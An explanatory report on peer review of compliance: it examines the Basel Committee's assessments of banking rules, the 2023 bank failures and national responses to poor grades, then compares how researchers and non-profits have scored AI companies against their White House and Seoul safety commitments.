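These supervisors meet in a "supervisory college", which the home supervisor normally chairs. They exchange information about the bank, compare their views of its risks, and plan examinations to avoid repeating work or leaving part of the group unsupervised. Each supervisor keeps its own legal powers and duties, and the college usually has no authority of its own, although European Union law requires some joint decisions.

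The arrangement works best when the supervisors' interests align. When a bank is in trouble, a host supervisor has a good reason to keep cash in the local subsidiary, where it protects local depositors, even if another part of the group needs it more. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) reports that, during the turmoil, groups had liquid assets in one legal entity that they could not transfer to another. The paper is by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that trains supervisors. The paper's lessons for supervisors include cooperating across borders and monitoring liquidity in each main entity as well as in the group.

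### How 32 banks rated the same borrowers

The Basel Committee has sometimes examined the figures that banks calculate under the rules, as well as the rules themselves. Some banks use their own models to set risk weights. For each borrower, they estimate the probability of default and the "loss given default", the share of the loan the bank would lose if the borrower failed to pay. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. Two banks can follow the same rules and reach different results. If both give a borrower a 1% probability of default, but one expects to lose 45% of the loan and the other 30%, the first bank's risk weight will be one and a half times the second's.

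By 2013, outside analysts had noticed large differences in banks' average risk weights and suspected that some banks were using their models to look safer than they were. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) investigated these differences using confidential supervisory figures that the analysts did not have, covering 102 banks and mostly from June 2012. For the 67 banks with comparable figures under both Basel II and the older Basel I rules, average risk weights for credit under Basel II ranged from 11% to 62%.

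Risk weights can vary widely between banks for good reason. A bank that mostly lends to safe governments should have lower risk weights than one that lends to small companies. The Committee estimated that differences in banks' assets explained up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights, and that the rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors.

To isolate those practices, the Committee asked 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions to rate the same borrowers. Seventeen of the banks were from Europe, eight from Asia and Australia, and seven from North America. The list of borrowers contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it had a real exposure, which was sensible because a bank is likely to have thought harder about a borrower that owes it money. For most comparisons, the Committee specified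 the same type of loan, so differences in collateral or seniority should not have affected the answers much.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were, and especially not on how much the banks would lose in a default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Many banks used only a few values, or even one value for most of a portfolio.

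The Committee then measured how far banks' risk weights typically lay from the median for the same borrower. It recalculated this spread after replacing each bank's figure for one of the two estimates with the median.

| Borrowers | Spread with the banks' own estimates | Spread with the same probability of default | Spread with the same loss given default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
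| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

*The spread is the standard deviation, across banks, of each bank's median percentage difference from the median risk weight.*

For every type of borrower, agreement on loss given default would have reduced the spread more than agreement on the probability of default. This is probably because large companies, big banks and governments rarely default, so a bank has few past losses to base its estimates on and has to rely on judgement or on figures from other kinds of loans.

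To show how this affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed that each bank had a ratio of 10% and replaced its risk weights for governments, banks and companies with the median weights. For example, a hypothetical bank might have €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which €40 billion come from these borrowers. If its risk weights for them are 20% below the median, using the median weights would raise the €40 billion to €50 billion (40 ÷ 0.8). Total risk-weighted assets would rise to €110 billion, and the capital ratio would fall to about 9.1%.

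For 22 of the 32 real banks, the ratio moved by no more than one percentage point. Of the other ten, two had falls of more than one point, the largest being 2.2 points, and eight had rises of more than one point, the largest being 1.8 points. Most of the banks far from the median had therefore been more cautious than their peers.

These figures are illustrations and could be too high or too low. The Committee assumed that each bank treated its other government, bank and corporate borrowers as it treated those on the list. On average, the list covered less than a tenth of banks' corporate exposures. The Committee also left the rest of the banks' business unchanged, including mortgages and other retail loans. When it applied the same deviations to all lending, the effect on capital was much larger, but it warned against relying on that result. It did not collect data on how much each bank had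 lent to each borrower, because they were sensitive.

The median can also be wrong. If most banks underestimated the risk of lending to governments, the median would be too low and a prudent bank would appear as an outlier. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk and that an unusual estimate was not necessarily wrong. It visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had applied estimates from loans to medium-sized companies to much larger ones, and others had adjusted their estimates by judgement because they had little reliable data.

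Some of the differences came from supervisors. The Basel standards then allowed authorities to wait until loans to households and public bodies were up to 180 days overdue, instead of 90, before counting them as in default, and about half the jurisdictions had done so to some extent. Authorities also differed on when a loan matures if the borrower can extend it. RCAP grades don't take permitted discretion into account, so part of this variation would have remained even if every country had been fully compliant.

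The Committee named the officials who worked on the study but not the banks, which appear only as numbers in a table and coloured bars on charts, sorted by region. An investor could learn that one bank's ratio would fall by 2.2 points but not which bank it was. Supervisors could do more with the results. Stefan Ingves, the Basel Committee's chairman, said in *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) that national supervisors and banks were using the information on banks' relative positions to improve consistency. During the visits, some banks reported that they had changed or were changing their models, in some cases because their home supervisor had followed up. The study could therefore have an effect without publicly naming the banks, but only because each bank had a supervisor who could follow up.

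The Committee had published a similar study of banks' trading books in January 2013, with 15 banks in the test exercise. In April 2016 it published a second one on ordinary lending, including loans to households and smaller businesses, according to vLex's *Basel Committee On Banking Standards Second Report On Risk-Weighted Assets*. Further studies are on hold. The Committee says that its later reforms changed how banks calculate risk-weighted assets, and that members must put them fully into effect before it can assess consistency. Nearly all members have announced that their banks must apply the new standards by April 2027.

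Waiting makes practical sense, because if one bank used the old rules and another the new ones, comparing their figures would reveal little about their models. But waiting also means the Committee is grading countries' new rules on risk-weighted assets without a new international comparison of the figures banks produce under them.

### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 these layers of review failed to prevent the most serious period of banking stress since the 2008 crisis. American authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March after its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Nine days later, the Swiss government announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse. Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse and two other American regional banks that failed that spring, Signature Bank and First Republic, together had more than $1 trillion in assets, according to the FSI.

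The Committee had graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant in 2013 and those of the United States largely compliant in December 2014. It had also assessed both countries' rules on the Liquidity Coverage Ratio in 2017. But when the banks failed, it had not yet graded either country on the Net Stable Funding Ratio or large exposures. Those reports came out in July 2023 for the United States and December 2023 for Switzerland. FINMA was still working on its self-assessment for the Swiss large-exposures report when Credit Suisse collapsed.

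An earlier grade would probably not have saved either bank. Silicon Valley Bank was outside much of what the Committee assesses. The Basel standards are meant mainly for "internationally active" banks but do not define the term. The Basel Committee explains that jurisdictions "have full responsibility in deciding on the scope of banks beyond internationally active ones" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, WSWS, 2024). The United States had chosen lighter rules for regional banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, so the bank did not have to meet the Liquidity Coverage Ratio or the Net Stable Funding Ratio, and it could leave unrealised losses on many of its bonds out of its regulatory capital.

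Those bonds had lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The Basel standard on this kind of interest-rate risk did not apply to the three American banks either, and it would not have set a minimum capital requirement if it had. The banks also held many large deposits above the insurance limit, which gave depositors a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. So a country can have largely compliant rules while a bank with over $200 billion in assets operates under weaker ones.

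Credit Suisse had no such exemption. Regulators treated it as important to the global financial system, and the full Basel III standards applied to it. Before it failed, it consistently reported a Net Stable Funding Ratio above the required 100%. The FSI explains that the ratio assumes deposits are more stable than Credit Suisse's turned out to be. The bank also needed a large part of its liquid assets for operations and payments during the day, so it could not use them for the withdrawals that the Liquidity Coverage Ratio is meant to cover. Swiss rules that matched the Basel standard exactly would still have had these weaknesses, and an RCAP team does not assess whether the standard itself is adequate.

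The remaining check was the supervisors, who had found problems at the banks and raised them with management. But the FSI concludes that their actions were "not timely or forceful enough to prevent failure". It recommends that supervisors look beyond the required ratios, pay close attention to banks that differ from their peers, and intervene early even when a bank meets every requirement. Intervening early is hard because a supervisor that restricts a bank in full compliance has to defend a judgement about the future, and if the bank then survives, the supervisor may seem to have overreacted.

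The Basel Committee's *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2023) put the banks' own risk management and governance first among the causes. FindKnowDo's *BCBS Considers Regulatory and Supervisory Lessons Learnt from 2023 Bank Failures* summarises the weaknesses the Committee found, including poor management of interest-rate, liquidity and concentration risk, a failure to see how risks were connected, and unsustainable business models. Jones's *Turmoil showed top level failures at banks, global watchdog says* (2023) quotes the Committee's chair, Pablo Hernández de Cos, as saying that some boards and senior managers had failed in "their most elementary responsibilities".

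The Committee is made up of rule-makers and supervisors, so it has an interest in a diagnosis that starts with the banks, though it also criticised supervision and raised questions about its own liquidity standards. Academics have put more weight on the authorities' role. *Banking Turmoil and Regulatory Reform*, a report by Acharya and several co-authors, discusses shortcomings of regulation, accounting and supervision that caused banks to fail even though the authorities had deemed them solvent. The two accounts are compatible, because the managers took the risks and the supervisors made too little use of their access to see those risks and their legal power to limit them.

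## Do countries change their rules after a poor grade?

Countries often correct their banking rules while an assessment is under way, because corrections made by the cut-off date count towards the grade. There is much less evidence that a poor grade makes them change the rules afterwards. The European Union and the United States, the two largest jurisdictions to fall short in the first round of assessments, received their grades for capital rules in December 2014. By October 2026 the Basel Committee had not regraded either set of rules.

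### Ninety corrections in China

China's bank regulator at the time, the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), brought its Basel III capital rules into force on 1 January 2013, and the Basel Committee began its assessment the same month. According to the Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013), the CBRC corrected about 90 of the issues that came up. The list of corrections fills more than 20 pages of the report.

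The CBRC made the corrections in four notices, all issued on 19 July 2013, the cut-off date. They covered banks' dealings with clearing houses, disclosures about capital, requirements for banks that want to use their own models, and technical clarifications in question-and-answer form. When it announced the result, the Basel Committee (2013) said the notices had "considerably improved the level of compliance". China was graded compliant overall and on 12 of the 14 components.

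The CBRC chose not to correct everything. For example, Chinese banks applied a fixed risk weight to loans to other Chinese banks. This was stricter than the Basel standard at the time, but it would have become too lenient if rating agencies had downgraded the Chinese government. The CBRC said it was willing to revise the rule if China's rating changed significantly. The assessors did not think this promise was enough and graded the component largely compliant.

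Other jurisdictions made corrections in the same way. Hong Kong and Mexico amended their capital and liquidity rules during their assessments, according to The Philippine Star's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015). EU authorities issued detailed standards during their assessment, which settled several of the team's early findings. But the annex on corrections in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the EU lists only one item, an action the EU intended to take.

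The contrast between 90 and one does not show that China felt more pressure from its peers. The Chinese rules were only months old when the assessors read them, and the CBRC had been bringing its rules closer to the Basel standards for a decade, so it would probably have made some of the changes anyway. Comparing their own rules with the Basel text for a review also helps officials find unintended gaps, which they may be glad to close without any pressure.

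Many of the corrections were also easy to make. No Chinese bank yet had permission to use its own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, so stricter requirements for such models did not immediately require any bank to hold more capital. Market risk made up less than 1% of banks' risk-weighted assets on average. The CBRC could also issue binding notices without new legislation. The number of corrections does not reflect any of this, because a missing definition and a serious loophole each count as one.

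The date of the notices is better evidence of the assessment's influence than their number. The CBRC issued all four on the last day that counted, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the assessment probably determined when the corrections came and brought some of them forward. Showing that pressure did more than that would require a case in which a government resisted a change that was costly for its banks and then made it because of the review. The EU had several deviations on which this can be tested.

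### The European Union and the United States

The EU adopted its Basel III law in June 2013. The assessment of the EU covered the nine member states that then belonged to the Basel Committee, including the United Kingdom. A Canadian supervisor led the team. The Committee published its report on the United States at the same time. The Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* gives the component grades for the United States.

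| Grade | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 components | 7 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 components | 4 components |
| Materially non-compliant (now "partially non-compliant") | Banks' own models for credit risk | Securitisation; standard method for market risk |
| Non-compliant | Counterparty credit risk | None |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

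The EU received its lowest component grade for exempting some derivatives from a capital requirement. Suppose an airline owes a bank €10 million under a derivative contract. If the airline's finances worsen, the contract loses value for the bank even if the airline has not missed a payment. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this risk, known as credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. EU law exempted contracts with pension funds, many public bodies and qualifying non-financial companies. Figures from the sample banks confirmed that the exemption materially raised their capital ratios.

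A second deviation allowed banks that used their own models for other lending to permanently exclude government debt from those models and apply the standard risk weight, which was often zero. Their models would typically have given it a small positive weight. Government debt that banks treated this way, permanently or for a transitional period, made up 9% of the sample banks' total exposures.

The EU also let banks multiply the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 0.7619. Basel III added a buffer of 2.5% to the minimum capital ratio of 8%, and 10.5% multiplied by 0.7619 is 8%. So a bank needed about as much capital for such a loan as it would have needed without the buffer. The European authorities justified the discount by citing local economic conditions, although it also applied to borrowers outside the EU.

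In their official reply, the European Commission, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank praised the assessors' rigour but promised little. They accepted that the CVA exemption was a deviation. But that September the Basel Committee had decided to make major changes to its own CVA standard, and the EU authorities thought it "difficult to justify" changing the law before they knew the outcome. On government debt, they pointed to guidelines that the European Banking Authority was due to issue by 2018.

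The EU authorities also disputed some findings, including one about banks that own insurance companies. The assessors had relied on a clarification the Basel Committee published in December 2011, six months after the European Commission drafted its law. The authorities argued that the clarification went beyond the agreed standard. The assessors accepted that the Commission had acted in good faith but applied the clarification because it was the Committee's current policy.

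The European Commission also published a statement on the day of the report, stressing that all 20 banks in the sample had more capital than the required minimum, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework*. The assessors did not disagree, but they were grading the rules, and a bank well above a lenient minimum today can move closer to it later.

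Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* explains that the Basel Committee published preliminary assessments of draft EU and US rules in October 2012. EU legislators adopted the law eight months after this warning, and the final text still received the second-lowest grade.

Changing the law afterwards was harder. The credit rating agency Fitch expected that the EU would have to change its capital regulation to correct all the major deviations, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on the changes. Bruegel thought the European Central Bank, which had just begun supervising the euro area's largest banks, could partly remedy the problem more quickly.

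### After publication

The Basel Committee published follow-up reports on the EU and the United States for each March from 2016 to 2019, but they rely on what the jurisdictions reported about themselves. Its list of assessments contains only two formal follow-ups for all its members, one of Japan's capital rules in 2016 and one of Mexico's liquidity rules in 2023. The next grades for the EU's and the United States' rules on risk-weighted assets are due in the second quarter of 2029, so the 2014 grades will be more than 14 years old by then.

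By then it will be difficult to tell what effect the 2014 grades had, because the standard has also changed. As the EU authorities expected, the Basel Committee revised its CVA standard, and members were supposed to apply the new version from January 2023. If the EU adopts stricter CVA rules, it may be responding to the new text rather than the old grade. If the Committee finds fewer deviations in 2029, that may be partly because the Committee has moved closer to the EU's position.

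Some jurisdictions acted soon after their reports came out. In March 2015 the Committee published overviews of what Brazil, China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland had done since their assessments, as The Philippine Star reported. But all five already had the top overall grade and only small deviations left to correct, so their experience is weak evidence of how a government responds to a poor grade.

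Only two jurisdictions, the EU and the United States, received poor grades, but they were home to 22 of the 30 banks that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) classified as most important to the global financial system. Fourteen were headquartered in the EU and eight in the United States, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014).

### Why agreement in Basel can fail at home

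The EU and the United States had both helped write the standards they did not follow. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*, attributes this to different groups having influence at different stages. Regulators negotiate the standards in Basel, usually without a specific mandate from elected politicians. Large international banks follow the talks closely and have the expertise and contacts to influence them. Smaller domestic banks have much less influence there. But when a standard has to become domestic law, they can turn to local politicians and to businesses that depend on them for loans, and together these groups can delay or change it.

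Quaglia tests this explanation on Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, and on Basel III, using official documents and interviews with policymakers and the industry. The Federal Reserve was the main force behind Basel II. Talks began in 1999, but the US Congress did not hold a hearing on Basel II until February 2003. American regulators planned to apply the new standard to about a dozen large banks and leave some 7,000 others under the old rules. An official study then suggested that the change would reduce the large banks' capital by about 15% on average. Small banks feared that this would give their biggest competitors an advantage, and most members of Congress had small banks in their districts. The regulators added safeguards and issued the final rules in December 2007, too late for Basel II to be in operation before the financial crisis.

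Estimates of Basel II's effect on capital in the EU ranged from a 3% fall to a 2% increase. Small banks had little reason to object, and the EU adopted the standard in 2006.

Basel III reversed the positions. Banks in continental Europe had asked the Basel Committee for lower capital requirements on loans to small businesses and for permission to count capital they had invested in insurance companies. After the Committee refused both requests, the banks lobbied national governments and the European Parliament, with support from business associations that warned companies would get less credit. The 2013 EU law granted both requests, and the assessors listed both concessions as material deviations the following year.

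American community banks also campaigned against Basel III. They sent regulators a petition on behalf of nearly 4,200 banks, and more than 50 senators wrote to support them. The regulators gave them some relief in 2013. That probably did little harm to the American grade, because most community banks are not internationally active. The EU applies one set of rules to all its banks, so a concession that small banks win can also benefit the largest ones.

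Quaglia's cases also allow a rough check on the grades, which did not exist when countries adopted Basel II.

| | Basel II, before the Committee gave grades | Basel III, with grades |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not in operation before the 2008 crisis | Largely compliant |
| European Union | Adopted on time | Materially non-compliant |

If the prospect of a grade were the main reason to comply, both jurisdictions should have done better on Basel III. Only the United States did, and by then the financial crisis had made stricter bank rules more popular there. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they fit Quaglia's explanation better, because each jurisdiction had trouble complying with the standard that put its domestic banks at a disadvantage.

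Two studies in the journal *Business and Politics* look beyond these cases. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, compiled a dataset on when the Basel Committee's members implemented each part of Basel III between 2011 and 2019. Mitchell finds that countries where companies get most of their finance from banks, rather than from capital markets, were faster to adopt the parts that favoured banks and slower to adopt the parts that did not. Mitchell argues that banks do not need to lobby for this, because a government that relies on them to finance the economy will want to protect them anyway. This statistical pattern cannot show what individual officials were thinking, but it suggests that late adoption is often more than an administrative problem.

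Coban studied Turkey through interviews with senior regulators and bankers in *Compliance forces, domestic policy process, and international regulatory standards* (2019). Turkish banks were sceptical of the Basel standards, but the regulator overcame their objections and pushed the standards through. It could do so because it had more resources, took part in international negotiations that the banks could not join, and benefited from a tradition of top-down policymaking. The study covers only one country, and regulators may overstate their role in interviews. Still, unlike the EU, Turkey and China each had a regulator that wanted to comply and had the power to act. A review seems most likely to change a country's rules where the officials who meet the assessors can also rewrite those rules.

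### More than three years late

The final Basel III standards were due on 1 January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements. By 30 September 2026, three quarters of the Basel Committee's members had published rules for all of the standards and 47% had them fully in force. The Committee reports that the revised rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor were in force in around 85% of member jurisdictions, the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) standard in nearly 70% and the revised market-risk standard in more than 40%.

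Progress in the previous year was slow. Three jurisdictions published additional rules from the final package, and the market-risk standard took effect in one more. The standard mostly affects banks with large trading businesses, which compete across borders, so a country that adopts it early may put its banks at a disadvantage until others follow.

American regulators were still proposing rules in 2026. The Committee treats a proposal as an earlier stage than a final rule and does not count it as adoption. The United States can therefore work on new rules for years without improving the adoption figure.

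The figures exclude Russia, which has not updated its information since the end of September 2021. The Committee has left it out of both the summary and the online dashboard. The monitoring relies on members' own reports, so a member that stops reporting drops out of it.

### Are the grades worth having?

The Basel Committee's *Progress report on Basel III implementation* claims that the countries assessed by then had promptly corrected the problems found, and that rules were stronger than they would have been without the reviews. The claim is plausible for technical corrections like China's. But the Committee was judging its own programme, and it had no comparable group of members outside the programme to show what would have happened without the reviews. It also made the claim before it had given final grades to the EU and the United States, where correction proved hardest.

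Grades can be useful even when a government ignores them. The Basel Committee says one purpose of the reviews is to maintain public confidence in the rules. A foreign investor or supervisor can learn little from a bank's capital ratio without knowing whether the bank's country calculates it in the usual way. The review of the EU, published in December 2014, showed where the EU's calculation was more generous than the Basel standard. Fitch considered compliance important for restoring investors' confidence in banks' risk-weighted assets.

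The EU's grade also made the other grades more credible. EU banks held about 52% of the world's banking assets, and nine EU member states had seats on the Committee. If Committee members had been trading favours, the EU would have been an obvious beneficiary, but the Committee graded it in the lower half of the scale and published the result.

However, investors could not use the report to correct the figures for a particular bank. To protect the banks' anonymity, the European Banking Authority gave the assessors only summary statistics, and the assessors took the quality of the data on trust. They could establish that the exemptions raised capital ratios, but in most cases could not even say how the effect differed between member states.

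Critics can reply that the method rewards correct wording. China issued its four notices on 19 July 2013 and received credit for them at once, before anyone could know how banks would apply them. A country can therefore improve its grade substantially within a day if its regulator has the power to publish the right text.

Critics also object that the reviews have least effect where compliance matters most. Quaglia calls the record "rather sombre", because the two main financial powers failed to comply with standards they had promoted themselves. Large members also have less to fear from a poor grade. A small country whose banks need access to foreign markets may worry that host supervisors will treat those banks with suspicion. Other countries would find it much harder to shut out banks from the EU or the United States. Neither the Committee nor its members have agreed on any penalty for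 a poor grade.

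## Who has scored AI companies against their voluntary commitments?

No official body grades AI companies on the commitments they made to the White House or in Seoul, so academics and non-profit organisations have tried to do so. They have no mandate and work mostly from documents that the companies choose to publish. Their scores differ widely, largely because they use different standards.

### Eight promises, 30 indicators

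*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined last, in July 2024. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim passage from the commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if the researchers found a public document from the company showing that it had done what the passage describes. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

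Even yes-or-no indicators required a lot of interpretation. The companies had promised, for instance, to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The researchers decided that, to pass, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 117, which the whole group then settled. The vague wording of the commitments was one of the main reasons for the disagreements.

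The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signers' business better. If so, a high score does not show that signing changed a company's behavior. The researchers also had no scores from before the commitments for comparison.

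The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 22.9% in the paper's detailed results and 17% in its abstract. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks for this commitment in the detailed table and zero in the introduction, but the commitment comes last either way. The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses.

The best result, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is high partly because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and mostly got the points automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%. Companies that largely do not build models apparently got no automatic points for securing model weights, although Wang and colleagues concede that this promise made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments distinguish between companies with different roles, and that companies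 report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months.

### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The easiest Seoul promise to check is that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page from around that time, lists eleven companies with a published policy, though xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, also graded what the companies had written, and reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both are on METR's list. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project considered every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

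*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study from the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions.

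One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks and a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework that does not mention the subject gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, a partial treatment 25% and a moderately detailed one 50%, with further steps up to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". No company reached 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, partly because most used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

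Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore does not depend on unsolved technical problems. This is clearest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

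These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. Companies at Seoul did not promise to manage risk the way a nuclear power station does, and Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. They also scored only companies that had published a framework. Six signatories, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, had broken their promise to publish one and so received no score, while Cohere had kept the promise and got 8%. The Basel Committee avoids this problem by listing a country without final rules as non-compliant.

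SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but the Basel rules would bar an assessor with such a connection from working on the case. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

### A report card for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates AI companies on 37 indicators, one of which is adherence to the Seoul commitments. The others include results on safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers, military use and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition of the index in July 2026.

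The institute's staff collected evidence from public sources and a 35-question survey until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew best. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each of six areas and then averaged the areas. It names the experts but keeps their individual grades confidential.

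Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, because its average of 2.28, on a scale where an A is worth 4, was just short of the 2.3 for a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on "existential safety", their preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade in that category, a D+.

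Because the institute averages its scores for the six areas, a company can make up for weak preparations with good disclosure. The Basel Committee does not allow this, and that difference alone would lower some companies' marks if a Basel team graded them on the same evidence.

Nine companies have marks from at least two of the White House study, SaferAI's study and the AI Safety Index.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practices, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
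|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not covered |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not covered |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the top in every column. But Google has more than three quarters of the available points in one column and a fifth in another, which would confuse anyone who took both to be scores for keeping promises.

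### Is Meta better than Google?

In SaferAI's study, Meta scores one point more than Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AI Lab Watch, a website that also scores developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the evidence.

SaferAI looked only at the text of the frameworks. Meta describes scenarios in which one of its models could contribute to a catastrophe and says it maps the steps that could lead to one. This earned it 41% for modelling risks, the highest score of the twelve companies. Meta also made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind scored 27% on measures to reduce risk, compared with Meta's 20%, but lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

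Other assessments, including AI Lab Watch's, also count safety research and model cards, which describe a new model and its test results, but SaferAI gives no credit for these. A research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits the company to keep doing it. So Meta can have made slightly firmer promises than Google DeepMind while having less safety work to show. Neither score shows whether Meta kept its promises.

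The one-point lead is also too small to mean much. With 65 criteria, a criterion of average weight counts for about 1.5% of the total, so raising its score from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points. Slightly more generous judgements on three criteria could have put Google DeepMind ahead.

The AI Safety Index reverses this order, grading Google DeepMind above Meta even for frameworks alone, with a C against a C-. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area but had its own panel do the grading. The panel also saw later evidence, including an update in which Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company.

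### What can a zero mean?

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point for a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to copy the model weights. The score would be the same whether OpenAI had no such programme at the end of 2024, had a good one but did not want to describe it to potential thieves, or had described it in a document the researchers missed.

Only one of the companies' commitments to the White House, to report on their systems' capabilities and limits, included a promise to publish evidence of what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it fair to judge companies by their disclosures because the commitments were public and the companies say they favour transparency. They also point out that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so it must be possible to publish something without helping thieves.

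The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, does not grade companies' investments in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. A company that says nothing about these investments therefore loses no points in the Institute's assessment. SaferAI gives a zero for anything a company's framework leaves out, because it holds that companies ought to document these practices publicly.

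SaferAI's approach makes most sense for promises to publish. Mistral AI promised a framework by a certain date and had not published one, so it broke its promise. But a lack of published information about security is weak evidence of a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies share sensitive details only with trusted actors such as their home governments. A company could have given its government a full account and still get a zero from a researcher who relies on its website.

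Surveys only partly solve this. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) answered the institute's 2026 survey. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a "significant limitation".

Researchers can sometimes detect a broken commitment from outside a company. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The framework was still a draft at the time. Outsiders could see that the model card was missing without access to xAI, but they would have had much more trouble detecting invented results in a published one.

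The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI developers on what they disclose to the public about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the indicators and added less open companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, but in the White House study, which used evidence from a year earlier, it scored zero for red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. A company can be open about its models in general without disclosing the evidence for a particular commitment.

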